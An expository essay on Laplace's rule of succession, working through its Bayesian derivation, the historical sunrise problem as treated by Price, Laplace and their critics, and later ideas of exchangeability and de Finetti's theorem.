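# Laplace's rule of succession and the first probabilities of a reasoner without experience

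## What Laplace's rule says and how it is derived

Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that an event will happen again, based on how often it has happened so far. If the event has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it will occur on the next trial is (s+1)/(n+2). The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the derivation in 1774 and later applied the rule to the rising of the sun. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, describes it as the classical attempt to reduce some forms of inductive inference to probability alone.

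A reasoner without experience can think and learn but has not yet observed anything. The formula addresses what such a reasoner should first expect of an event that may repeat, and how each trial should change that expectation. Adults almost never face this problem without relevant experience, because anyone who tries an unfamiliar switch has already tried thousands of others. A reasoner without that history has to base its first expectation on something else.

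Suppose a newcomer with no experience of machines, or of anything else, presses a button ten times, and a light comes on each time. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the light will come on at the eleventh press. If the light had stayed off all ten times, the probability of it coming on at the eleventh would be 1/12.

### Credence, chance and updating

The derivation needs two quantities, credence and chance, which are both called "probability" in everyday speech. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A chance, written p, is the unknown, fixed tendency of a trial to succeed. Here each press of the button is a trial, which succeeds if the light comes on and fails if it stays dark. The chance is a property of the button, so observations change only the newcomer's credences. The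 newcomer's credences before a set of observations are the prior, and the credence that the next trial will succeed is the predictive probability.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), Laplace used an urn holding two balls, each either white or black, to explain how credences should change. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in each possible content of the urn, then draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. How probable is white on the third draw?

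| Contents of the urn | Credence before | Probability of two whites | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two white | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| One white, one black | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Two black | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 5/12, and dividing each by 5/12 makes the new credences add up to 1. This is an application of Bayes's theorem, named after the English minister Thomas Bayes. The new credence in a hypothesis is the old credence times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of such products over all the hypotheses.

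The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this procedure into two steps, zeroing and rescaling. The reasoner lowers to zero the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor. The mixed urn allows four equally likely pairs of draws, and three of them include a black ball. The evidence excludes those three, so the mixed urn keeps only a quarter of its credence before the rescaling.

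White on the third draw has probability 1 if both balls are white and 1/2 if only one is. Averaging these values, weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, gives a predictive probability of 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

That figure depends on the prior. Suppose the person believed instead that somebody had tossed a fair coin for the colour of each ball. The mixed urn would then start at 1/2 and the other two at 1/4 each, and the same two white draws would lead to 5/6. Bayes's theorem works with either prior. Nor does it guarantee that seeing a hundred black ravens should make a reasoner more confident that the next raven will be black. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows, that depends on the details of the prior. Philosophers call the search for further rules about priors the problem of the priors, and Laplace's rule amounts to one answer to it.

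### From the uniform prior to the formula

In the two-ball urn, the chance of white can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The newcomer knows nothing that restricts the button's chance in this way. Laplace treated the unrestricted case in his 1774 memoir, which *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler 1986) calls the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, or reasoning from events back to their causes. In the problem, as quoted in *Laplace* (Kuusela 2012), an urn contains infinitely many white and black tickets in an unknown ratio. Someone has drawn a certain number of each and wants the probability that the next will be white. The newcomer faces the same problem with the button, though no urn is involved.

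The newcomer begins with a uniform prior on p, which spreads credence evenly over all values from 0 to 1. Each exact value gets zero credence, since there are infinitely many of them, but every interval gets credence equal to its length. The credence that p lies between 0.3 and 0.4 is 1/10, and so is the credence that it lies between 0.9 and 1. The prior density is therefore 1 everywhere in the range. The usual justification for this prior is the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal credence when nothing known favours one over another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*.

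Next comes the probability of the observations for each value of p. If the chance of a light is p, the chance of darkness is 1−p. Once p is settled, the presses have no influence on one another, so their chances multiply. A particular series of n presses with s lights has the probability

p^s (1−p)^(n−s)

whatever the order of the lights. Presses bear on one another only through what they reveal about p.

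Because the prior density is 1, multiplying by it changes nothing. What remains is the division by the total, which for a continuous range of hypotheses is an integral instead of a sum:

∫₀¹ p^s (1−p)^(n−s) dp = s! (n−s)! / (n+1)!

This is a beta integral, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (4! = 24, and 0! is defined as 1). The formula can be proved by repeated integration by parts. Each round raises the power of p by one, lowers the power of 1−p by one and leaves a fraction in front. After n−s rounds only a power of p remains, which is easy to integrate, and the fractions combine into the factorials.

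Dividing gives the newcomer's credences about p after the trials, known as the posterior:

(n+1)! / (s! (n−s)!) × p^s (1−p)^(n−s)

The prediction is again an average. The newcomer multiplies each value of p by its posterior density and adds up, which means integrating once more, now with one extra factor of p. The same beta integral applies, with s+1 in place of s and n+1 in place of n:

(n+1)! / (s! (n−s)!) × (s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)! = (s+1)/(n+2)

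When all ten presses produce a light, the probability of the observations is p^10, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/11. The posterior is therefore 11p^10, and the average of p under it is 11 × 1/12 = 11/12.

Besides this average, the posterior gives the probability that the chance lies in any given range. The newcomer's credence that the chance of a light exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^11, or about 0.69, and the credence that it falls below one half is 1 in 2048. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes set out to find this kind of probability, that an unknown chance lies between two given limits. His friend Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, two years after Bayes's death. The essay does not state the formula for the next trial as its result.

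Averaging over p takes into account values a little below 1, which make ten lights almost as likely as 1 does. The single most probable value after ten lights is 1, and a newcomer who predicted from it alone would be certain of the eleventh. *On the Probability of Causes and of Future Events* also identifies the most probable chance as the one that makes the observations most likely.

| Trials so far | Predictive probability of success |
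|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 1 success | 2/3 |
| 2 successes | 3/4 |
| 10 successes | 11/12 |
| 10 failures | 1/12 |

The first press raises the newcomer's probability by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. An eleventh light would add only 1/156, while a dark eleventh press would lower the probability from 11/12 to 11/13, or about 0.85. Keynes thought the first-trial probability of 1/2, in the first row, was inconsistent with a derivation that begins by calling the probability unknown. Two white draws from the two-ball urn gave 9/10, while the table gives 3/4 for the same evidence of two successes. The urn's figure is higher because the urn allowed no chance strictly between 1/2 and 1, so two white draws made it likely that both balls were white.

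### One imaginary success and one imaginary failure

After s successes in n trials, Laplace's formula gives the next trial a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the observed share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If ten presses have all turned on the light, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. Without the additions, the share s/n would give certainty after a single success and the undefined value 0/0 before the first trial.

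The formula can also take the form of a weighted average:

(s+1)/(n+2) = n/(n+2) × s/n + 2/(n+2) × 1/2

Laplace's rule takes a weighted average of the observed share of successes, s/n, and the starting value of 1/2. The weights are n, the number of real trials, for the observed share and 2 for the starting value, as if it came from two imaginary trials. The number of imaginary trials is the prior weight. After two real trials the observed share and the starting value count equally, and after ten the observed share has five sixths of the total weight.

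The extra two can be explained with a physical model from Bayes. Someone throws a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and draws a line through the point where it stops. The position of the line sets the unknown chance of success. Each further throw counts as a success if the ball stops to the left of the line and as a failure if it stops to the right. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt use this model in *Laplace's Rule of Succession* to prove the rule without calculus. Suppose five more balls have stopped, two to the left of the first ball and three to the right. The six balls leave seven gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them because every ordering of the balls is equally likely. Three gaps are to the left of the first ball and four are to the right, so the probability that the next ball stops on the left is 3/7.

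With n further balls there are n+2 gaps, and s balls on the success side make s+1 gaps there. Ten successes in ten throws leave eleven gaps on that side out of twelve. (The gaps differ in width on any actual table. Equal probability holds for someone who knows the order of the balls and not their positions.)

The imaginary trials, one light press and one dark, are added to the simple count, not to the uniform prior. A newcomer who started from the uniform prior and then added them would get (s+2)/(n+4), counting the starting assumption twice. Laplace himself compares a prior to past evidence. When the values of p are not equally probable beforehand, he multiplies the probability of the observations by a function expressing the unequal credences, and remarks that this is the same as starting from equal credences and having observed a second, independent result.

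### Every number of successes is equally likely

The uniform prior concerns p, which nobody ever sees. It also has a consequence for things the newcomer can see, and for some purposes the consequence is easier to judge. Before the first press, how probable is it that exactly s of the next n presses will produce a light? Each particular series with s lights has the probability s!(n−s)!/(n+1)!, the value of the beta integral. The number of such series is n!/(s!(n−s)!). Multiplying the two leaves

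1/(n+1)

with s gone from the formula. For ten presses the possible totals run from 0 to 10, and each of the eleven has a probability of 1/11. Someone who knew the chance to be exactly 1/2, as with a fair coin, would give ten lights in a row a probability of 1/1024. The newcomer, who has no such knowledge, finds ten lights no more surprising than five.

Bayes relied on this property to defend the uniform prior. Price reports in his covering letter that Bayes at first assumed that equal intervals of p deserve equal credence, then worried that the assumption "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable". In the published essay, Bayes instead argues that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect one number of successes in a given number of trials more than another. The same is true of the ball on the table, so he concludes that the same calculation applies to both.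 Equal probabilities for the counts, for every number of trials, are possible only if the prior on p is uniform, so the argument is better than it may look. But it assumes that ignorance means indifference between counts, and a critic could reject that as readily as the original assumption.

The rule can also build up the probability of a whole series, one trial at a time. Take success, failure, success, success. The first success has a probability of 1/2. After it, the probability of another success is 2/3, so that of a failure is 1/3. One success and one failure bring the probability of success to 2/4, and two successes and one failure bring it to 3/5. Zabell gives the product:

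1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

Moving the failure to the front gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, the same four fractions. Moving it to the end gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20. Trials are called exchangeable when, as here, the order of the results doesn't affect the probability of the series. Three successes and a failure can come in four orders, so their total probability is 4 × 1/20 = 1/5, which matches the formula 1/(n+1) for four trials.

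A person can derive Laplace's rule without mentioning p by assuming that the trials are exchangeable and that every count is equally probable. Suppose the machine allows exactly eleven presses, and the newcomer gives each possible total of lights, from 0 to 11, a credence of 1/12. If the first ten presses all light the lamp, the total must be ten or eleven. Ten lights in a row were certain if the total is eleven, but had a probability of only 1/11 if the total is ten, because the single dark press had to fall in the last of eleven equally probable places. Since the two totals started with equal credence, the odds on another light are 11 to 1, a probability of 11/12.

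The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier published this finite version in 1799, and the answer is the same whether the machine allows eleven presses or eleven million. The historian Isaac Todhunter called the agreement with Laplace remarkable. Zabell explains that equal credence in the totals, together with exchangeability, fixes the probability of every possible series, so the finite version and Laplace's assign the same probabilities up to the last press. The finite version also avoids two objections to the original derivation, that it involves infinitely many trials and that it assigns probabilities to a probability.

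### The choices inside the derivation

The arithmetic is correct, but a critic can dispute the several decisions the newcomer made before the first press. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt are right that the rule follows from an assumption of ignorance about the chance and does not justify that assumption.

The newcomer assumed that all eleven presses were repetitions of one event with the same chance of producing light. But a battery may be running down, or the light may come on only when the button is pressed in daylight, and presses of a second button across the room may or may not belong in the same count. The newcomer also assumed two outcomes, light and dark. A reasoner who counted red light, green light and darkness as three equally likely outcomes would give each a starting probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

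The uniform prior treats every possible total number of lights as equally likely. A newcomer might, with some justification, instead treat every individual sequence as equally likely, giving each of the 1024 possible patterns of ten presses the same credence, and likewise for any longer run. The predictive probability of a light would then still be 1/2 even after ten thousand lights, so the newcomer would never learn anything from the presses.

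Because the prior has a weight of 2, the first few presses change the estimate a lot. A reasoner who began with fifty imaginary lights and fifty imaginary dark presses would also start at 1/2, but ten real lights would raise the estimate only to 60/110, about 0.55.

The last decision, which is easy to miss, is to give zero credence to an exceptionless law. After ten lights, the newcomer may well suspect that this button always works, so that every trial, past and future, succeeds. That law corresponds to the single value p = 1, and the uniform prior gives any single value a credence of zero. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior credence, so it stays at zero after any number of lights, even as the predictive probability for the next press approaches 1.

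## The sunrise problem worked through

Philosophers used the sunrise as an example of learning from experience well before anyone calculated its probability. David Hume discussed it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) mentions a discussion from 1695. As Zabell recounts, Hume thought that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise "only probable" would seem ridiculous, even though only experience assures us of it. He held that some conclusions from experience are stronger than any probability and leave no room for doubt, though he is better known for arguing that no reasoning can justify such conclusions. Richard Price, in 1763, and Laplace, in 1814, both applied probability calculations to the sunrise.

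Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, call the sunrise problem an important benchmark for any method of learning from data. They use it to represent any series of independent trials that have all succeeded. Most disputes over the problem are about whether sunrises fit that description.

### Price's newcomer

Price sent his friend Bayes's essay to the Royal Society and wrote an appendix to it with all the numerical examples. In the appendix, he imagines a person "just brought forth into this world" who must work out from observation alone what causes what. The sun would probably be the first thing to catch this person's attention. Once it had set, the person would have no idea whether it would ever come back. After it comes back once, Price puts the odds at 3 to 1 "for some probability" of a second return.

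Price's odds of 3 to 1 mean that the newcomer should have a credence of 3/4 that the chance of a return is greater than one half. A reader may easily mistake 3/4 for the probability of the next sunrise. Price is clearer earlier in the appendix, where he gives the odds as three to one "for somewhat more than an even chance".

The calculation starts from the uniform prior on p, here the chance of a return. After n returns and no failures, the credence that p lies below some value a is a^(n+1). The credence that p exceeds one half is therefore

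1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

One return gives a probability of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1. Two returns give 7 to 1 and three give 15 to 1. After n returns the odds are 2^(n+1) − 1 to 1. Ten returns give 2047 to 1, which agrees with the 1 in 2048 found earlier for the button.

Price counts returns, so n is one less than the number of times the newcomer has seen the sun appear. Stigler explains that the newcomer could not have wondered about the sun before it first appeared, having no idea that there was one. The first appearance raises the question, so Price doesn't also use it as evidence for the answer. Price compares it to the first throw of a die with an unknown number of sides, which shows only that the die has the side thrown. The same caution would apply to a newcomer who had no idea that a button could produce light. Ten lights would then count as nine returns, and Laplace's formula would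 give 10/11 for the next press instead of 11/12.

Next Price supposes that the newcomer has seen the sun return a million times. He puts the odds that another return is likely at "the millioneth power of 2, to one". His own formula gives a slightly different answer, 2^1,000,001 − 1 to 1. Zabell points out that the exponent should be the number of risings, which is one more than the number of returns, and that Price left out the −1. The wrong exponent halves the odds. If Price had meant a million risings including the first, only the −1 would be missing, but he writes of a million returns. The difference doesn't affect his argument, since both numbers have more than 300,000 digits.

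After a million returns, there is little doubt that the chance of another exceeds one half, and Price goes on to ask how close it comes to certainty. He finds a probability of 0.5352 that the true odds on a return are at most 1,600,000 to 1, and a probability of 0.5105 that they are at least 1,400,000 to 1. The halfway point is about 1,443,000 to 1, so the newcomer should think it as likely as not that the sun fails more often than once in 1.44 million days.

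Price wanted this result. He writes that no finite number of returns of the sun could produce "absolute or physical certainty", which contradicts what Hume had said about the sunrise. The appendix never names Hume, but Stigler shows that Price used the same figures openly against him in 1767, with a million high tides in place of the sunrises. Hume had argued that long and uniform experience of nature outweighs any testimony for a miracle. Price answered that if the odds on each tide were 1,600,000 to 1, we should expect a failure somewhere in the next 1,600,000 tides. Hume wrote to him that this way of putting the dispute was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but apparently never felt a need to retract his argument.

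### Laplace's bet

Laplace asked a more direct question: how probable is it that the sun will rise tomorrow? In the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace places the earliest date in history five thousand years back and counts 1,826,213 days since then. (A Gregorian year averages 365.2425 days, so five thousand of them make 1,826,212.5.) The sun rose on every one of those days, so the number of successes and the number of trials are the same, and the rule gives

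(1,826,213 + 1)/(1,826,213 + 2) = 1,826,214/1,826,215

Laplace states this as a bet of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise again. The 1902 English translation drops a digit from the number of days and prints it as 182623. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that Laplace believed the earth to be five thousand years old, but his text gives that figure only for the beginning of history.

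Price and Laplace start from the same uniform prior, and if they count the same trials they arrive at the same posterior. They then ask it different questions, and the answers move apart quickly:

| Returns counted | Odds that the chance of a return exceeds one half (Price) | Odds on the next return (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 15 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
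| 10 | 2047 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,001 − 1 to 1 | 1,000,001 to 1 |

The row for a single return is simple enough to take apart. The newcomer has a credence of 3/4 that the chance lies above one half, and the chances in that upper range average 7/9. The other 1/4 goes to chances below one half, which average 1/3. For the next return this gives

3/4 × 7/9 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 2/3

Price's answer is the 3/4 at the start of this sum, and Laplace's is the 2/3 at the end. Someone can be nearly certain that a chance exceeds one half and still be unsure about the next trial, because the chance might be only 0.6. So Price's odds roughly double with every return, while Laplace's go up by one.

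The French naturalist Buffon confused the two questions. In 1777, according to Zabell, he retold Price's story almost word for word without naming the source. Buffon took the earth to be 6,000 years old and concluded that the odds on the sun rising the next day were 2^2,189,999 to 1. Price's formula gives odds of about that size that the chance of a sunrise exceeds one half. For the sunrise itself, Laplace's rule would have given Buffon about 2.19 million to 1. Laplace complains, directly after his own calculation, that Buffon did not know the true way to get from past events to the probability of future ones.

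### The ignorance that the numbers assume

Neither Price nor Laplace thought that a well-informed person should accept these odds. Price warns that his deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". Anyone who has watched the world for a while will have found it mostly regular, and may reasonably have strong expectations after one or two trials. Price compares this to finding stored objects. If we have often found objects of one sort lying together, finding one in a new place leads us to expect many more there. He sees no conflict with his calculation, because we learned about other regularities by the same kind of reasoning.

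In the sentence after the bet, Laplace adds the caveat that the probability is "incomparably greater" for someone who has understood from the phenomena as a whole what governs the days and seasons, and who sees that nothing can stop it at present. His term for what governs them is *principe régulateur*, a regulating principle. Zabell points out that the English translation mistranslates this as "the principal regulator of days and seasons", which sounds like a reference to God.

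Laplace doesn't say how much greater the probability is, but an invented case shows where the increase comes from. Suppose an astronomer gives a credence of only 1/100 to a theory on which the chance of a missed sunrise is one in a billion on any given day, and spreads the other 99/100 evenly over all values of p. If the theory is right, 1,826,213 sunrises in a row had a probability of 0.998. On the uniform prior, they had a probability of 1 in 1,826,214. Bayes's theorem then raises the astronomer's credence in the theory from 0.01 to more than 0.9999, and the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about 1 in 970 million. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 1.8 million for the same record. The astronomer's figure is lower because the astronomer gave extra credence to one specific theory from the start. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt make the general point that the rule treats all rates of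 sunrise as equally likely beforehand, which nobody who knows some physics can do.

Many critics overlooked Laplace's caveat and, Rathmanner and Hutter report, declared the rule invalid because its probability for the sunrise was absurd. That probability is much too low for anyone who knows a little astronomy, as Laplace himself said. But the objection doesn't apply to a reasoner without experience, who lacks the knowledge that makes the probability look absurd.

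The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who did more than anyone to spread Laplace's methods in Britain, called the probabilities the rule gives "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". This is right for the sunrise but seems wrong as a general claim, because other knowledge can also lower a probability.

### A child of ten and a man of eighty

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a counterexample in which each year of life is a trial. A child of ten has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the child will live another year. For a man of eighty, it gives 81/82. On these figures, the child is almost seven times as likely as the man to die within the year.

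Anyone who knows how people age would put the child's probability well above 11/12 and the old man's somewhere below 81/82. This further knowledge raises the child's figure, as De Morgan described, but lowers the old man's.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the rule does not apply here, because we have previous knowledge and because the trials are not independent. These defences are separate and protect the rule to different degrees. The previous knowledge is that we have seen or heard of many people growing old and dying, which the rule does not use. We can remove this knowledge by replacing the two people with two sealed machines, one that has run for ten days and one that has run for eighty, and supposing that a newcomer knows nothing else about either. The rule's answers, 11/12 and 81/82, then look sensible, and most people would prefer to bet on the machine with the longer record. So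 the absurdity in the original case comes from applying the rule while knowing about ageing.

The problem with the trials is different because it remains even when the reasoner is ignorant. Laplace's derivation assumes a constant chance and exchangeable trials, but the order of results matters for a human life, since years of survival can only come before the year of death. A newcomer who didn't know this might apply the rule to an old man without being careless, but the prediction would still be bad.

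### Whether sunrises are like draws from an urn

According to Zabell, the statistician R. A. Fisher observed that the rule follows mathematically from certain assumptions, so critics can fault an application only where those assumptions fail. One assumption is that the trials resemble draws from an urn with unknown contents. The Marquis de Condorcet, Laplace's older mentor, saw no difficulty in applying this to the sunrise. In 1785 he wrote that we expect the sun to rise for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball from among ten million white ones. He thought the two expectations differ only in how probable they are.

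For us, sunrises differ from draws from an urn because the order of the outcomes affects their probability. Drawing white then black is exactly as probable as drawing black then white. Most people would think it very improbable that the sun rises tomorrow and fails to rise the day after, but far more improbable that it fails to rise tomorrow and rises the day after. Zabell concludes that sunrises are not exchangeable and that the rule was the wrong tool for them. That conclusion is right for anyone who knows what it would take to stop a sunrise, but Price's newcomer doesn't know this and so has no reason to treat the two orders differently.

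Prevost and L'Huilier, who proved the finite version of the rule, objected to Condorcet on other grounds in 1799. They wrote that everyone who sees a natural event repeat comes to expect it, including children and animals that calculate nothing. They held that this conviction is instinctive, while the kind a fraction expresses is reasoned and to some extent artificial, and that either can exist without the other. This is a more believable account than Condorcet's of how people come to expect the sunrise. But it does little to weaken the rule, which concerns how strongly a reasoner should expect the next success, not how people or animals form their expectations.

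The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked the same passage nearly a century later. He wrote that the probability of drawing the black ball is one in ten million, and that anyone who gives another figure is mistaken, but that the probability of the sunrise varies from one mind to another. In his view, a philosopher misled by false science who announces that the sun will soon go out is no more mad than Condorcet.

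Bertrand's contrast between the urn and the sunrise depends on Condorcet's choice of an urn with known contents, for which the chance is known and fixes everyone's credence. The urn in Laplace's problem has unknown contents, so the probability of a given draw varies with the prior, as it did for the two-ball urn, and is no more objective than the probability of a sunrise.

But part of the objection still applies to the rule itself. If credences about the sunrise may differ from one reasoner to another, only the uniform prior makes 1,826,214 to 1 the correct bet. A second newcomer, just as ignorant, might begin with fifty imaginary sunrises and fifty imaginary failures. After Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises, the second newcomer's odds would be only about 36,500 to 1. Knowledge of astronomy can't explain the difference, since neither newcomer has any.

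John Venn, the English logician who named the rule, raised a problem about the trials when he criticized William Stanley Jevons, a logician who had studied under De Morgan. Jevons had written that a person who sees a shark for the first time, accompanied by a pilot fish, should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Stigler notes that Jevons gave odds of 1 to 1 in his first edition, which is what Price's way of counting would give, and never explained the change.

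Venn first replied that anyone able to recognise and name the fish must belong to a world where people have often seen them. This objection is that the reasoner knows too much, which Price and Laplace had already conceded. The rest of his reply is harder to answer. He asked whether the pilot fish must swim ahead of the shark and at the same distance, and whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark must be the same. He could not see how anyone could even state the problem in numbers the first time an event occurs.

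Price would presumably have agreed about the first occasion, since he refused to count it. But counting from the second occasion doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide that it is a second occasion of the same thing. Total ignorance doesn't help with that decision and may make it harder, because a newcomer who has seen one light follow one press has no experience to suggest whether the hour, the finger or the force of the press matters.

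## Deciding which events count as repetitions

Venn asked what makes one occasion a repetition of another. Later writers put the question in terms of the reasoner's credences. A reasoner treats trials as repetitions when it judges them exchangeable, and much of Laplace's derivation follows from that judgement alone.

### Three presses of the button

Three presses can turn out in eight ways. With L for light and D for dark, the newcomer's credences are exchangeable if LLD, LDL and DLL have the same probability as one another, and so do LDD, DLD and DDL. The newcomer then only has to settle four credences, for zero, one, two and three lights. Under Laplace's rule each total has a probability of 1/4, so LLL has a probability of 1/4 and LLD has 1/12. A newcomer who suspected that the light fades with use would give LLD a higher probability than DLL, and so would not be treating the presses as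 repetitions.

Four urns can reproduce any exchangeable credences about three presses. They each hold three balls, of which zero, one, two and three are white, respectively. Someone picks an urn with probabilities equal to the newcomer's credences for the four totals, then draws all its balls in random order. The same construction works for any number of trials.

The English logician W. E. Johnson made the judgement explicit in 1924. His permutation postulate holds that all orders of a given number of successes and failures are equally likely. Zabell credits him with replacing the vague comparison between nature and an urn with the condition that observations resemble draws from an urn exactly to the extent that a reasoner judges them exchangeable. To get Laplace's rule, Johnson also had to assume that every total number of successes is equally likely, which he later gave up for a more general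 assumption.

Exchangeability also reduces the number of credences a reasoner needs. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, considers someone about to see 1,000 ravens, each black or white. There are 2^1000 possible sequences, a number with 302 digits, and no mind could store a separate credence for each. If the credences are exchangeable, 1,001 are enough, one for each possible total of black ravens. That may help explain why people reason this way, but it is not evidence that the order of events is irrelevant.

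### Why the size of the urn does not matter

In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad considered the case of ravens and in effect counted each bird only once, which is like drawing balls from a finite urn without replacement. He assumed that every possible number of black balls was equally likely and derived Laplace's rule for an urn of any size, as Prevost and L'Huilier had in 1799.

A small case shows why. Take a three-ball urn in which zero, one, two and three white balls each have a probability of 1/4, and draw two balls. Both are certain to be white if all three are, and have a 1/3 chance of being white if two of the three are. The probability of two whites is therefore

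1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3

By the same reasoning, two blacks also have a probability of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So the totals for the two draws are equally likely, as they were for the whole urn. Leaving one ball behind keeps the totals equally likely whatever the size of the urn. One can therefore shrink an urn of a million balls to eleven, one ball at a time, without changing any probability for the first eleven draws. Laplace's endless series, in which all totals are also equally likely, gives the same probabilities as both urns up to the eleventh trial.

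Putting each ball back after it is drawn changes the probability that the next one is white. After two white draws, the two-ball urn in the earlier example gave a probability of 9/10 for a third. A ten-ball urn gives about 0.79, and the probability falls towards Laplace's 3/4 as the number of balls increases. Zabell warns that the literature often confuses drawing with and without replacement; even Keynes wrote that the rule fails for a finite urn.

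Broad did not assume that birdwatchers draw ravens at random, since they see only the ones nearby. He also noticed a separate problem, that the rule gives little support to the claim that all ravens are black.

### De Finetti's theorem

Laplace's derivation began with a fixed unknown chance. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that a reasoner can do without it. Suppose the presses go on for ever, and the newcomer's credences are exchangeable over every finite stretch of them. The newcomer must then be certain that the share of lights settles down to some limit in the long run. And for some prior on p, the probability of any particular series of n presses with s lights equals the average of

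p^s (1−p)^(n−s)

under that prior. These are the credences of someone who believes that every press has the same unknown chance p of producing light. The newcomer need not believe anything of the kind. A person who thinks that machines have no chances, only causes, will make the same predictions as one who thinks they do, provided that both hold the same exchangeable credences. The prior on p becomes a set of credences about the long-run share of lights.

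Exchangeable credences are guaranteed to match a prior on an unknown chance only if the series is endless. Someone who draws both balls, one after the other, from an urn containing one white and one black gives the orders WB and BW a probability of 1/2 each. These credences are exchangeable, but no prior on an unknown chance could produce them. Two whites would be impossible only if the chance of white were certainly zero, and then WB would be impossible too.

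The theorem also implies that, after a long enough record, the newcomer must expect the future share of lights to be close to the past share. The prior makes almost no difference, so long as it doesn't rule out values near that share. Zabell regards this as one of the few cases in which a deep problem of philosophy was solved directly. Schwarz objects that a person who starts out confident of seeing 100 black ravens and then a white one breaks no rule of probability, and after the hundredth black raven will confidently expect a white one. Schwarz is right that the theorem gives this person no reason to change. It describes how someone who already treats the trials as repetitions has to learn from them, but it leaves open Hume's problem of why anyone should treat them that way.

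### The general formula

De Finetti also gave a formula that covers every exchangeable series, with or without equally likely totals. After r successes and s failures in n trials, the probability of another success is

(r+1) / ((r+1) + (s+1)R)

where R is the probability, before any trial, of exactly r successes in n+1 trials, divided by the probability of r+1 successes. The derivation takes two steps. If the next trial succeeds, the record becomes one particular order of r+1 successes and s failures, and its probability is that of the total r+1 shared equally among all such orders. If the next trial fails, the record is one order of r successes and s+1 failures. Comparing the two shares gives odds of (r+1) to (s+1)R.

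When R is 1 the formula reduces to (r+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. After ten lights in ten presses it becomes 11/(11+R), and everything turns on how the newcomer compared ten lights in eleven presses with eleven in eleven:

| Credence before the first press | R | Probability of an eleventh light |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven lights ten times as probable as exactly ten | 1/10 | 110/111 |
| Both totals equally probable (Laplace) | 1 | 11/12 |
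| All 2,048 patterns equally probable | 11 | 1/2 |
| Eleven lights impossible, exactly ten possible | Infinite | 0 |

Past successes can even make future ones less likely. Suppose a reasoner draws without replacement from an urn of twenty balls, knowing that half are white. The probability of white is 1/2 on the first draw. After one white ball, nine of the remaining nineteen are white, so the probability falls to 9/19. De Finetti's formula gives the same result, because the probability of exactly one white in two draws is 20/38 and that of two whites is 9/38, which makes R equal to 20/9. After ten whites, an eleventh is impossible. Venn had objected to Laplace's rule with examples in which success makes further success less likely, and de Finetti's formula covers them.

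This can't happen at the start of an infinite exchangeable series. A first success either moves credence towards higher values of p or leaves it unchanged, so it never makes a second success less probable. The half-white urn behaves differently because it holds a limited number of balls.

### When the order carries information

Suppose the newcomer presses the button twelve times and gets six lights and six dark presses. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for the thirteenth press, whichever of these records the newcomer saw:

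| Record | What it looks like | Changes from one press to the next |
|---|---|---|
| LLLLLLDDDDDD | A trend | 1 |
| LLLDDDLLLDDD | Streaks | 3 |
| LDLDLDLDLDLD | Dependence on the last result | 11 |

After the first record, most people would expect darkness, perhaps because a battery has died. After the last, they would expect light, because each press seems to reverse the one before. Counting the changes between light and dark gives a rough test of whether order matters. Six light and six dark presses can come in 924 orders, with six changes on average. Only two of those orders have a single change, and only two have eleven, so either extreme is strong evidence that order matters. The streaks are weaker evidence, since 62 of the 924 orders have three changes or fewer.

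A newcomer whose credences are exchangeable cannot use this evidence, because it gave every order the same probability in advance and so learns nothing from the one that occurs. To notice a pattern, it must have given the pattern some credence beforehand, though very little is enough. Suppose it gave 1/100 to the idea that light and dark alternate, with either equally likely to come first, and 99/100 to Laplace's assumptions. The alternating record has a probability of 1/2 on the first idea and 1/12,012 on the second. The credence in alternation therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.98, and the probability of light at the thirteenth press rises to about 0.99.

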